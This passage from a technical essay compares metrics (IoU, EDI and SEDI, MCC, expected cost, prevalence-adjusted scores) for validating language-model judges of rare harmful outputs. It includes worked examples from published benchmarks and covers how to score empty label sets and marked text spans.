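and the symmetric version, which doesn't change if the two labels are swapped, is

SEDI = [log f − log s − log(1 − f) + log(1 − s)] / [log f + log s + log(1 − f) + log(1 − s)].

The numerator of SEDI is the log odds ratio with its sign reversed, and the denominator rescales it to between −1 and 1. Both indices are 0 when a judge flags outputs at random.

EDI need not vanish as events become rarer. When flags stay in proportion to events, f is roughly βp, so log f is close to log p for very small p. Under the assumed decay, log s is close to δ × log p. The log p terms cancel in the formula, and EDI settles at (1 − δ) / (1 + δ). For the Eskdalemuir forecasts, it settled near two thirds, which corresponds to a δ of 0.2, so each tenfold drop in event frequency cut the hit rate by about 37%.

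The next table applies that rate of decay to a judge that catches 60% of harmful outputs when prevalence is 10% and, at every prevalence, flags as many outputs as are harmful.

| Prevalence | Sensitivity | IoU | Cohen's kappa | Log odds ratio | EDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 3.5 | 0.72 |
| 1% | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 4.6 | 0.68 |
| 0.1% | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 6.0 | 0.67 |
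| 0.01% | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 7.6 | 0.66 |

Judged by IoU, the judge gets much worse down the table; judged by the log odds ratio, it keeps improving. EDI hardly changes. But the judge in the bottom row misses 85% of the harm, and its EDI doesn't reflect this. A steady EDI means that performance is decaying at a steady rate, which is useful to someone studying a forecasting system but less useful to someone relying on it.

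The stable limit depends on how often the judge flags outputs. Ferro and Stephenson advise recalibrating first, so that the number of flags equals the number of events. If the judge scores each output, an evaluator can do this by moving the threshold. Many language-model judges answer only yes or no, so they have no threshold to move. EDI and SEDI still summarise such a judge's two error rates, but the indices may not approach a meaningful limit as the harm becomes rarer.

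Finley's tornado forecasts have the same limitation, since he issued 100 warnings for 51 tornadoes. His hit rate of 0.549 and false positive rate of 0.0262 give an odds ratio of about 45. The logarithms of f and s are −3.643 and −0.600, so EDI is 3.044 / 4.243, or 0.72. Adding the other two terms gives a SEDI of 3.814 / 5.066, or 0.75. Both scores are far higher than his IoU of 0.23, although nearly three quarters of his warnings were false.

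Three judges from earlier show how much the choice of score matters.

| Judge | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Log odds ratio | EDI | SEDI | IoU at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.60 | 0.5% | 5.70 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Sensitive | 0.90 | 5% | 5.14 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Loose | 0.97 | 10% | 5.67 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.09 |

EDI and SEDI rank the loose judge first and the cautious judge last, as Youden's J does, while IoU reverses that order. EDI also equals 1 for any judge that misses no harmful outputs, even one that wrongly flags half of all harmless outputs. SEDI gives such a judge no score, because it is undefined when any cell of the confusion matrix is zero.

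### Recalculating a score at a chosen prevalence

Evaluators can also keep a familiar score and standardise the prevalence. Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024) recommend this in *Mind your prevalence!* for models that classify chemicals, for example as toxic or non-toxic. Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence determine the proportions in all four cells of the confusion matrix, so evaluators can recalculate any score built on those proportions at another prevalence from the same sensitivity and specificity. Balanced accuracy, for instance, is raw agreement recalculated at 50% prevalence.

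Converting IoU to a new prevalence p means putting p and the judge's s and f into the earlier formula, p·s / (p + (1 − p)·f). At 50% prevalence, this simplifies to s / (1 + f).

*SARSteer* (2025), which tests a method for making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, provides counts that can be used to calculate IoU at different prevalences. Annotators labelled 500 responses without seeing the judge's labels. The judge and annotators agreed that 183 were unsafe, the judge alone flagged 43, and the annotators alone flagged 3. The IoU is 183/229, or 0.80, in a sample where 37% of responses were unsafe. The judge's sensitivity is 0.984 and its false positive rate is 13.7%. At those rates, the IoU would be 0.87 if 50% of responses were unsafe and 0.07 if 1% were.

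The figure for 1% is accurate only if the judge would mistake ordinary harmless outputs for harmful ones as often as it did these responses. It probably wouldn't, because *SARSteer* attributes the false alarms to safe responses that touch on dangerous topics, which are less common in ordinary traffic.

Guesné and colleagues recommend 50% as the common reference prevalence. For a rare harm, that reference hides the most important difference between judges, their false positive rates. With sensitivity held at 0.90, cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 0.5% raises IoU only from 0.86 to 0.90 at 50% prevalence, but from 0.15 to 0.60 at 1%. A common reference of 1% would be more informative for judges of rare harms.

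The evaluator should also give the IoU at the prevalence expected in deployment, since the IoU at a common reference prevalence can't show what share of flags will be wrong in deployment. The two scores may rank judges differently, as with the two policy-violation judges that changed places at a prevalence of about 11.5%. Plotting scores over a range of prevalences would show any such change within that range. Guesné and colleagues report that Brabec and colleagues wanted evaluators to make these plots and always state the prevalence of the test set.

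Converting a score to a low prevalence magnifies the effect of any uncertainty in the false positive rate. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 raises no false alarms on 200 harmless outputs. By the rule of three, its false positive rate could still be as high as 1.5%, so its IoU at 1% prevalence could be between 0.36 and 0.90. An interval is therefore at least as necessary for the converted score as for the original.

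### The Matthews correlation coefficient

The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, is the ordinary correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones, with harmful counted as 1 and harmless as 0:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for unrelated labels. If the human labels are correct, MCC is the ρ from the earlier comparison of judges, so for a rare harm it is close to the square root of precision times recall. Dice is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is often similar to MCC. The judge with eight hits, seven false alarms and two misses has an MCC of 0.65 and a Dice of 0.64.

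MCC accounts for chance agreement but still changes with prevalence, although researchers often choose it because they believe it copes with imbalanced labels. The sensitive judge's MCC is 0.85 when half of all outputs are harmful, 0.36 at 1% and 0.12 at 0.1%. Guesné and colleagues give an example where positives are common. When they restricted a model to chemicals it was suited to, its sensitivity rose from 0.68 to 0.71 and its specificity from 0.85 to 0.89, but its MCC dropped from 0.52 to 0.38 because the share of positives had risen from 60% to 90%. When MCC was recalculated at 50% positives, the restriction raised it from 0.54 to 0.61.

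In *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, Ferrer (2022) objects to MCC for a different reason. MCC equals Youden's J multiplied by a factor that grows as the split between flagged and unflagged outputs becomes more uneven, and Ferrer sees no reason to reward an uneven split. In one of Ferrer's test sets, with 100 positives and 900 negatives, one system catches ten positives with no false alarms. Another catches all 100 but wrongly flags 810 negatives. J is 0.10 for both, while MCC is 0.30 for the first and 0.10 for the second.

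For measuring harm rates, though, MCC's ranking seems right. With the second system, an evaluator would need about eight times as many outputs to detect a small difference between models, because its false alarms obscure that difference. Ferrer's objection is stronger when missing a harm has very serious consequences, since MCC can't take them into account.

### Putting a price on each error

None of the measures above lets the evaluator specify how much worse a missed harm is than a false alarm, but each still implies a trade-off between the two. For IoU, one extra hit makes up for 1/IoU extra false alarms, which is two when the judge's IoU is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.1. There is no obvious reason to give hits more weight relative to false alarms when the judge is worse.

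Expected cost makes the exchange rate explicit. If a missed harm costs as much as C false alarms, the average cost per output, measured in false alarms, is

expected cost = C × p(1 − s) + (1 − p)f.

Ferrer recommends dividing this cost by that of the better of two trivial judges, one that flags nothing (C × p) and one that flags everything (1 − p). A normalised cost of 0 is perfect, and anything above 1 means the evaluator would do better to give every output the same label. The evaluator can set p to the prevalence expected in deployment, even if the validation set has a different one.

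The table gives normalised costs at a prevalence of 1%, where lower is better.

| A miss costs as much as | Cautious judge | Sensitive judge | Loose judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 0.90 | 5.05 | 9.93 |
| 10 false alarms | 0.45 | 0.60 | 1.02 |
| 50 false alarms | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 100 false alarms | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Evaluators can usually choose a judge by estimating roughly how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case of weapons help, even if they can't give an exact number. The cautious judge is the best choice if that number is below about 15, the sensitive judge if it is between about 15 and 71, and the loose judge if it is above about 71. At a prevalence of 0.1%, both boundaries are about ten times higher.

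Raw agreement counts a miss and a false alarm equally. Youden's J, by the reasoning given earlier, counts a miss as 99 times as bad at 1% prevalence, which is why it favours the loose judge. Expected cost also clarifies the argument over Finley, who caught 28 tornadoes but raised 72 false alarms. His forecasts were better than never predicting a tornado if a miss was at least 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm, which hardly anyone would dispute.

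The formula gives every false alarm the same weight, which is wrong when people have time to read only some of the flagged outputs, as in the earlier comparison of reading loads.

Medical researchers use a closely related measure called net benefit, which subtracts a weighted share of false alarms from the share of true positives. Ferrer prefers normalised cost because net benefit lacks the fixed reference value of 1. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) classifies such scores by how they treat error costs and class balance. It is easy to confuse error costs with class balance, and J combines them because prevalence determines its costs.

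### What the general reviews advise

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) gives the broadest set of recommendations, which 73 specialists in medical and biological imaging agreed on through repeated surveys and workshops. For classifying whole images, the closest task to judging outputs, it recommends expected cost when some mistakes are worse than others. Otherwise it recommends raw agreement, balanced accuracy or MCC, depending on prevalence in the validation set and the target population. It also recommends a separate measure for each class and, where the system produces scores, a measure that covers all possible thresholds. IoU and Dice are its defaults for outlining structures within an image, and it treats the choice between them as a matter of preference.

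In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) tested common scores against five properties, including independence from prevalence and a known score for guessing. Only balanced accuracy had all five without any adjustment to the prevalence. Opitz still doesn't name a best score, and recommends reporting several along with the recall for each class. Readers can use those recalls to predict precision at a new prevalence, but they can't use precision from one data set to predict recall in another. Of the 42 overview papers Opitz read from language-processing contests, only about a quarter gave a formula for their score and about a tenth gave a sensible reason for choosing it.

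The sharpest disagreement is over MCC. Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, advise against both MCC and F-scores and recommend expected cost for all classification tasks. *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) supports them with an argument from decision theory that MCC matches no fixed table of gains and losses, so it will rank some classifiers wrongly whatever the user's priorities are.

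Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues (2021), in *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them*, favour a family of scores that includes MCC. They proved that no score for yes-or-no labels can have three attractive properties at once:

- it improves whenever a mistake is corrected;
- it gives random labels the same expected score however many are positive;
- it can be converted into a true distance, so that two sets of labels both close to a third can't be far from each other.

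IoU has the first and third properties, and MCC has the first two. The distance property helps somewhat when human labels may be wrong, because it limits how much a judge's IoU against those labels can differ from its IoU against the correct labels. If the human labels have an IoU of 0.9 with the correct ones, the two scores differ by at most 0.1. When harms are rare, human labels are often much less accurate than that, and the limit is too loose to help.

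Opitz criticises MCC because an additional error can sometimes raise it. Gösgens and colleagues show that this can't happen with only two labels, so the criticism doesn't apply to a yes-or-no judge. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether the evaluator can assign costs to errors. An evaluator who can should use expected cost. Ferrer and *Metrics Reloaded* agree on this, but they are not fully independent sources, because Ferrer was a member of the *Metrics Reloaded* consortium.

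Ebert and Milne, the least sympathetic to IoU, think it is useful only when the number of true negatives is unknown or undefined, but an evaluator who labels whole outputs normally knows that number. This objection is a good reason to report the false positive rate as well. It is a weaker reason to drop IoU, because IoU still shows more directly than J how numerous false alarms are relative to real cases.

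### Use with language-model judges

Log odds ratios, EDI and SEDI seem to be absent or very rare in published validations of language-model judges, and MCC does not appear to be common either. Balanced accuracy has become more common, through Collot and colleagues and the audit of jailbreak judges, but most teams still report agreement and kappa. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that its judge matched human labels on 87.6% of 900 texts, and usefully adds that the judge called 58 non-hateful texts hateful and 19 hateful texts non-hateful. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety tests that combine text with other media, chose its validation sample according to the judge's labels, so it adjusts the agreement to the full population. It also reports kappa.

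*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) uses a judge to decide whether a model gave the unsafe answer that a question was designed to elicit. On 100 examples, the judge agreed with one annotator 96% of the time, with a kappa of 0.92. Together, these figures imply that about half of the examples were positive, but they don't determine what the IoU would be if unsafe answers were rare. If the four disagreements were evenly divided between misses and false alarms, sensitivity is 0.96, the false positive rate is 4% and IoU is 0.92, but at 1% prevalence the IoU would be 0.19. If all four were misses, there were no false alarms and the IoU could stay at 0.92 at any prevalence. The difference doesn't matter for the benchmark itself, where unsafe answers are common, but using the same judge on ordinary traffic would require the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

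## Several harm categories, marked passages and empty label sets

So far each output has had a single yes-or-no label. Some evaluators want to know which of several harms an output contains, or which words in it are harmful. The judge and the person then each produce a set of categories or characters for every output, and IoU is an obvious way to compare them. The evaluator still has to combine the scores from many outputs into one. When harm is rare, most of the sets are empty, and the result can depend almost entirely on how the evaluator scores them.

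### Pooled and mean IoU

Call the judge's set of labels for output i Aᵢ and the person's set Bᵢ. Pooled IoU adds up all the intersections and all the unions before dividing:

pooled IoU = Σ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / Σ |Aᵢ ∪ Bᵢ|.

Mean IoU divides first and then averages over the N outputs:

mean IoU = (1/N) × Σ ( |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / |Aᵢ ∪ Bᵢ| ).

Here |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| is the number of labels that both gave to the output, and |Aᵢ ∪ Bᵢ| is the number that at least one of them gave.

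Suppose the judge and the person together assign five different labels to one output and agree on four of them. On a second output, each assigns one label, and the labels differ. The IoUs are 4/5 and 0/2, so mean IoU is 0.40 and pooled IoU is 4/7, or 0.57. Pooled IoU weights each output by the size of its union, so the first output counts two and a half times as much as the second. This weighting suits an evaluator who wants to count labels, while mean IoU fits better if someone will act on each output as a whole.

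"Mean IoU" can also mean an average over categories instead of over outputs. PerMetrics' *JSS*, the documentation for a Python function that calculates Jaccard scores, uses the term this way, following computer vision. A paper that reports a mean IoU should therefore state what the average is taken over.

### When neither rater marks anything

If the judge and the person both mark nothing in an output, its IoU is 0/0. This doesn't affect pooled IoU, because the output adds nothing to the total intersection or the total union. For mean IoU, evaluators must choose whether to count the output as 1, count it as 0, or drop it.

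IoU is 0/0 only when both sets are empty. Two empty sets are identical, so counting the result as 1 is surely right for a single output. It becomes a problem when 99% of outputs are blank and the evaluator averages over all of them. The table shows three cases with 1,000 outputs each.

| Case | Mean IoU, blanks count as 1 | Mean IoU, blanks count as 0 | Mean IoU, blanks dropped | Pooled IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
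| 990 blank, 10 with no labels in common | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 990 blank, 10 with identical labels | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 983 blank, 8 with the same single label, 9 flagged by one side only | 0.991 | 0.008 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

In the first row, the judge and the person never agree on a harm, yet mean IoU is 0.99 if outputs that both leave blank count as 1. Rarity raises the score here, although it usually lowers IoU. A judge that labelled nothing would also get 0.99. If those blank outputs count as 0 instead, a perfect judge would score only 0.01.

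The third row is the judge from the first example, with eight hits, seven false alarms and two misses. With a single category and blanks counted as 1, each output's IoU is 1 if the judge and the human label agree and 0 if they don't, so mean IoU equals raw agreement. Counting blanks as 1 therefore restores the credit for harmless outputs that an evaluator might have chosen IoU to avoid.

Readers can undo the rule if they know the share e of outputs that both sides left blank. If J is the mean IoU on the remaining outputs, then

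mean IoU with blanks as 1 = e + (1 − e) × J, so J = (mean IoU − e) / (1 − e).

If 99% of outputs are blank (e = 0.99), a mean IoU of 0.995 corresponds to a mean of only 0.5 on the rest (J = 0.5). Readers can't calculate J without e, so a published mean that omits e is almost useless for a rare harm.

An evaluator who drops blanks should drop only the outputs that both sides left blank. Dropping every output that the *person* left blank would also remove all the judge's false alarms on harmless outputs. The judge in the third row would then score 8/10, which is its recall.

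Chance-corrected coefficients can also be undefined when no rater finds any harm. In *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, Breithaupt, Choi and colleagues (2025) had a language model check every remark that a voice agent made while interviewing people with suspected dementia. Two people checked five of the interviews, each with roughly 50 to 60 remarks by the agent. Neither they nor the model found any antisocial or impolite remarks. Raw agreement was 100%, but Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, was undefined. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and both were zero. Kappa would also be 0/0, because chance agreement would be 1.

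"Undefined" describes the evidence more accurately than 100% does, because the sample contained no rude remarks. It shows that the model rarely calls a polite remark rude, but not whether the model would notice a rude one. Including a few rude remarks written for the purpose would have provided a first test.

One rare label that did occur was whether the agent had misunderstood someone. The model agreed with one person 94% of the time and with the other 95% of the time, but alpha was only 0.65 and 0.49, respectively. These figures imply an IoU of about 0.5 with the first person and 0.35 with the second. The low alphas therefore reflect a modest overlap in flags, as low kappas do, although Breithaupt and colleagues attribute such values to the label's rarity.

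### Why each category needs its own row

A pooled score can hide poor agreement on a rare category even when there are no blank outputs. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), which gives unusually complete figures, examines how organisations respond when AI systems cause harm. GPT-5-mini read descriptions of the responses to 6,893 recorded incidents and gave each up to five of 32 labels, such as court action, withdrawal of a feature or denial of responsibility. Two people then labelled 300 of the records without seeing the model's labels or each other's.

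The two people shared 931 of the 1,417 labels that at least one of them gave, for a pooled IoU of 0.66. The model's pooled IoU was 0.76 with the first person and 0.81 with the second. In the same order, the kappas were 0.76, 0.84 and 0.88, and mean IoU was slightly higher than pooled IoU, at 0.68, 0.78 and 0.83. Popchanovska and colleagues count two empty label sets as an IoU of 1, but this can't have made much difference, because they drew the sample from records that the model had already classified, and the two people gave almost five different labels per record between them.

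They also publish the four counts for every category, from which anyone can calculate IoU. The table gives six of the 32.

| Category | Both people | One person only | IoU, two people | Kappa, two people | IoU, model and first person | IoU, model and second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental impact management | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Courts and law enforcement | 50 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
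| Whistleblower protection | 10 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Denial and defensive actions | 20 | 22 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Societal impact assessment | 20 | 27 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Conflict of interest protections | 1 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| All 32, pooled | 931 | 486 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The two people agreed on only one of the ten records that either of them labelled as conflict of interest protections, an IoU of 0.10, although their raw agreement on that category was 97%. Ten records are very few, but even the upper end of a rough 95% interval for the IoU is about 0.40. This disagreement barely affects the pooled score, which would rise only from 0.657 to 0.661 if the category were left out.

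A likely explanation for the low agreement on "conflict of interest" is that the two people understood the label differently. The model gave it to six records. The second person gave it to all six, and the first person to only one. Averaging the model's two scores would hide that disagreement. Rarity alone doesn't explain the low agreement, because environmental impact management was about as rare in the sample, and the people and the model agreed on it every time.

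The result for denials matters more to the study, which treats them as a separate kind of response because they do nothing to reduce harm. The overlap between the model's labels and the first person's is only 0.36. Popchanovska and colleagues conclude that the model and the people differ within the normal range of interpretation, and that the labels are good enough for totals over thousands of records. That conclusion is fair for court cases, but an estimate of how often companies deny responsibility would depend on which person's reading was accepted.

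Sampling affects the rows too. To make sure that rare categories appeared in the sample, the team took every record with a label that the model had used fewer than ten times. The sample therefore included all six records that the model had labelled as conflict of interest, but only about one in 23 of the others. The second person found two cases that the model had missed. If each represents about 23 records, the model missed around 47 in the full collection, and its IoU with the second person falls from 0.75 to about 0.11. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on two records, but it is a reason not to rely on the 0.75.

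An average over categories gives rare ones more influence than pooling does. For the two people it is 0.64, close to the pooled 0.66, because the sample had already evened out the categories. In ordinary traffic the gap can be much wider. Suppose a judge and a person share 900 of 1,000 flags for insults and none of ten flags for help with weapons. Pooled IoU is 900/1,010, or 0.89, while the category average is 0.45. PerMetrics also offers an average weighted by how often each category truly occurs, which would be about 0.90 here and would hide the weapons result as much as pooling does. Even the unweighted 0.45 could describe two categories with mediocre scores, so only separate rows show that the judge and the person never agreed on a weapons flag.

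The category average also brings back the problem of 0/0, because a long list of harms usually includes some that neither side used. Suppose a judge has an average IoU of 0.50 on the six categories that at least one side used in a sample, and neither side used the other four. The average over all ten is 0.70 if unused categories count as 1 and 0.30 if they count as 0. Leaving them out keeps it at 0.50. PerMetrics' documentation gives no rule for this case. In a table with a separate row for each category, the evaluator can write "no cases".

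### Marked passages

Annotators can also mark the exact words that are false or harmful. The sets then contain characters instead of categories, and IoU is the number of characters that the AI judge and the annotators both marked divided by the number that either marked. *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes Mu-SHROOM, a contest of this kind in which software had to find hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) in language models' answers in 14 languages.

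When the annotators marked nothing in an answer, the contest's rule for empty sets gives a system a score of 1 if it also marks nothing and 0 if it marks even one character.

*UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the strongest entries, from the University of California, Santa Cruz. Team members marked the English validation answers themselves and averaged an IoU of 0.43 against the organisers' labels, with individual scores from 0.37 to 0.48. The team's best system scored 0.57 on the same answers. The team took this as a sign that simple prompting, with good background material, can detect hallucinations more accurately than people.

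The 14-point gap shows that the system was better at reproducing the organisers' markings, not necessarily that it was better at finding errors. The team had automatically tuned the system's prompt to raise its IoU with the organisers' labels, so the system could learn where those annotators tended to start and end a passage. The people on the team had no such training. The paper acknowledges that they also lacked the exact reference material and may have followed different guidelines, and adds that people often marked different words even when they agreed about which fact was wrong.

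Because its own annotators agreed so poorly, the team also tried MaxIoU, a more lenient score that compares a system with each annotator separately and keeps the highest result. This avoids penalizing a system for choosing one reasonable passage over another. But adding annotators can raise the maximum and never lower it, and a system that matched one careless annotator exactly would score 1. MaxIoU is therefore safer to use for tuning a judge than as evidence that the judge is reliable.

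The contest's 2026 successor asked systems to find errors in what models write about images. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a best average IoU of 0.51 over four languages. That figure isn't comparable with the 2025 scores because the rule for counting a character as false changed. In 2025 more than half of the annotators had to mark it, but in 2026 one was enough, so a single person's mistake could end up in the reference labels.

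The written rule for empty sets in 2026 gives a score of 1 to items with "empty predictions or references". Read literally, this rule would give a perfect score to a system that never marked anything. The organisers can't have applied it that way, because one of their baselines never marked anything and the best systems beat the baselines by 30 to 40 points. Presumably both sets had to be empty. The difference would matter a lot to anyone who reused the rule, and one paper submitted to the contest is about how a system's scores depend on how often it abstains.

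### Passage length and the amount of marked text

IoU on passages measures both whether two raters found the same problem and whether they marked the same boundaries. Boundaries matter most for short passages. If a person marks the wrong year "1912" and the judge marks "in March 1912", they have found the same error but share only four of thirteen characters, for an IoU of 0.31. The same nine extra characters on a 200-character passage would give an IoU of 0.96. A judge of short factual slips will therefore tend to score lower than an equally good judge of long harmful instructions. Pooling gives long passages even more influence, since one 400-character passage counts as much as a hundred four-digit years.

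The share of text that people mark affects character-level IoU in the same way that prevalence affects output-level IoU. A judge that marks an entire answer gets an IoU equal to the share of the answer that people marked. It would score 0.05 on answers that are 5% false and 0.60 on answers that are 60% false, which is about the same as the Santa Cruz team's best English test-set result of 0.61. A judge that marks nothing gets a mean IoU equal to the share of answers in which people marked nothing, if IoU is set to 1 when both label sets are empty. *SemEval-2025 Task 3* reports scores for both of these trivial systems, and evaluations of safety judges should too.

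When harm is rare, a judge that marks nothing can score higher than one that finds every harmful passage, if two empty label sets count as an IoU of 1. Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs each contain a harmful passage of 200 characters. One judge marks 140 of the 200 characters in each passage, for an IoU of 0.70, but also marks 30 harmless characters in each of 20 other outputs, which score 0. The remaining 970 outputs score 1, so its mean IoU is (970 + 7) / 1,000, or 0.977. A judge that marked nothing would score 0.990, because it would match the human labels on all 990 harmless outputs.

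Dropping the 970 blank pairs ranks the judges correctly, with 7/30, or 0.23, for the first and 0 for the second. Pooled IoU also ranks them correctly, but it gives the first judge a higher score, 1,400/2,600, or 0.54, because the false alarms are short, although each one would still send someone to read a harmless output.

The 0.23 mixes two things that an evaluator would want to know separately. If blank pairs are dropped,

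mean IoU = (outputs both marked / outputs either marked) × mean IoU on the outputs both marked.

The first factor is the yes-or-no IoU from earlier sections, here 10/30, or 0.33. The second, 0.70, measures only how well the marked passages overlap. A team that sends flagged outputs to human readers would care mainly about the first factor, since a reader who opens the right output will probably find the harmful passage even if the judge marked only part of it. A team that uses the judge to delete harmful text automatically would need both factors to be high. The same split works for sets of harm categories, where the second factor measures agreement about the type of harm on outputs that both sides flagged.
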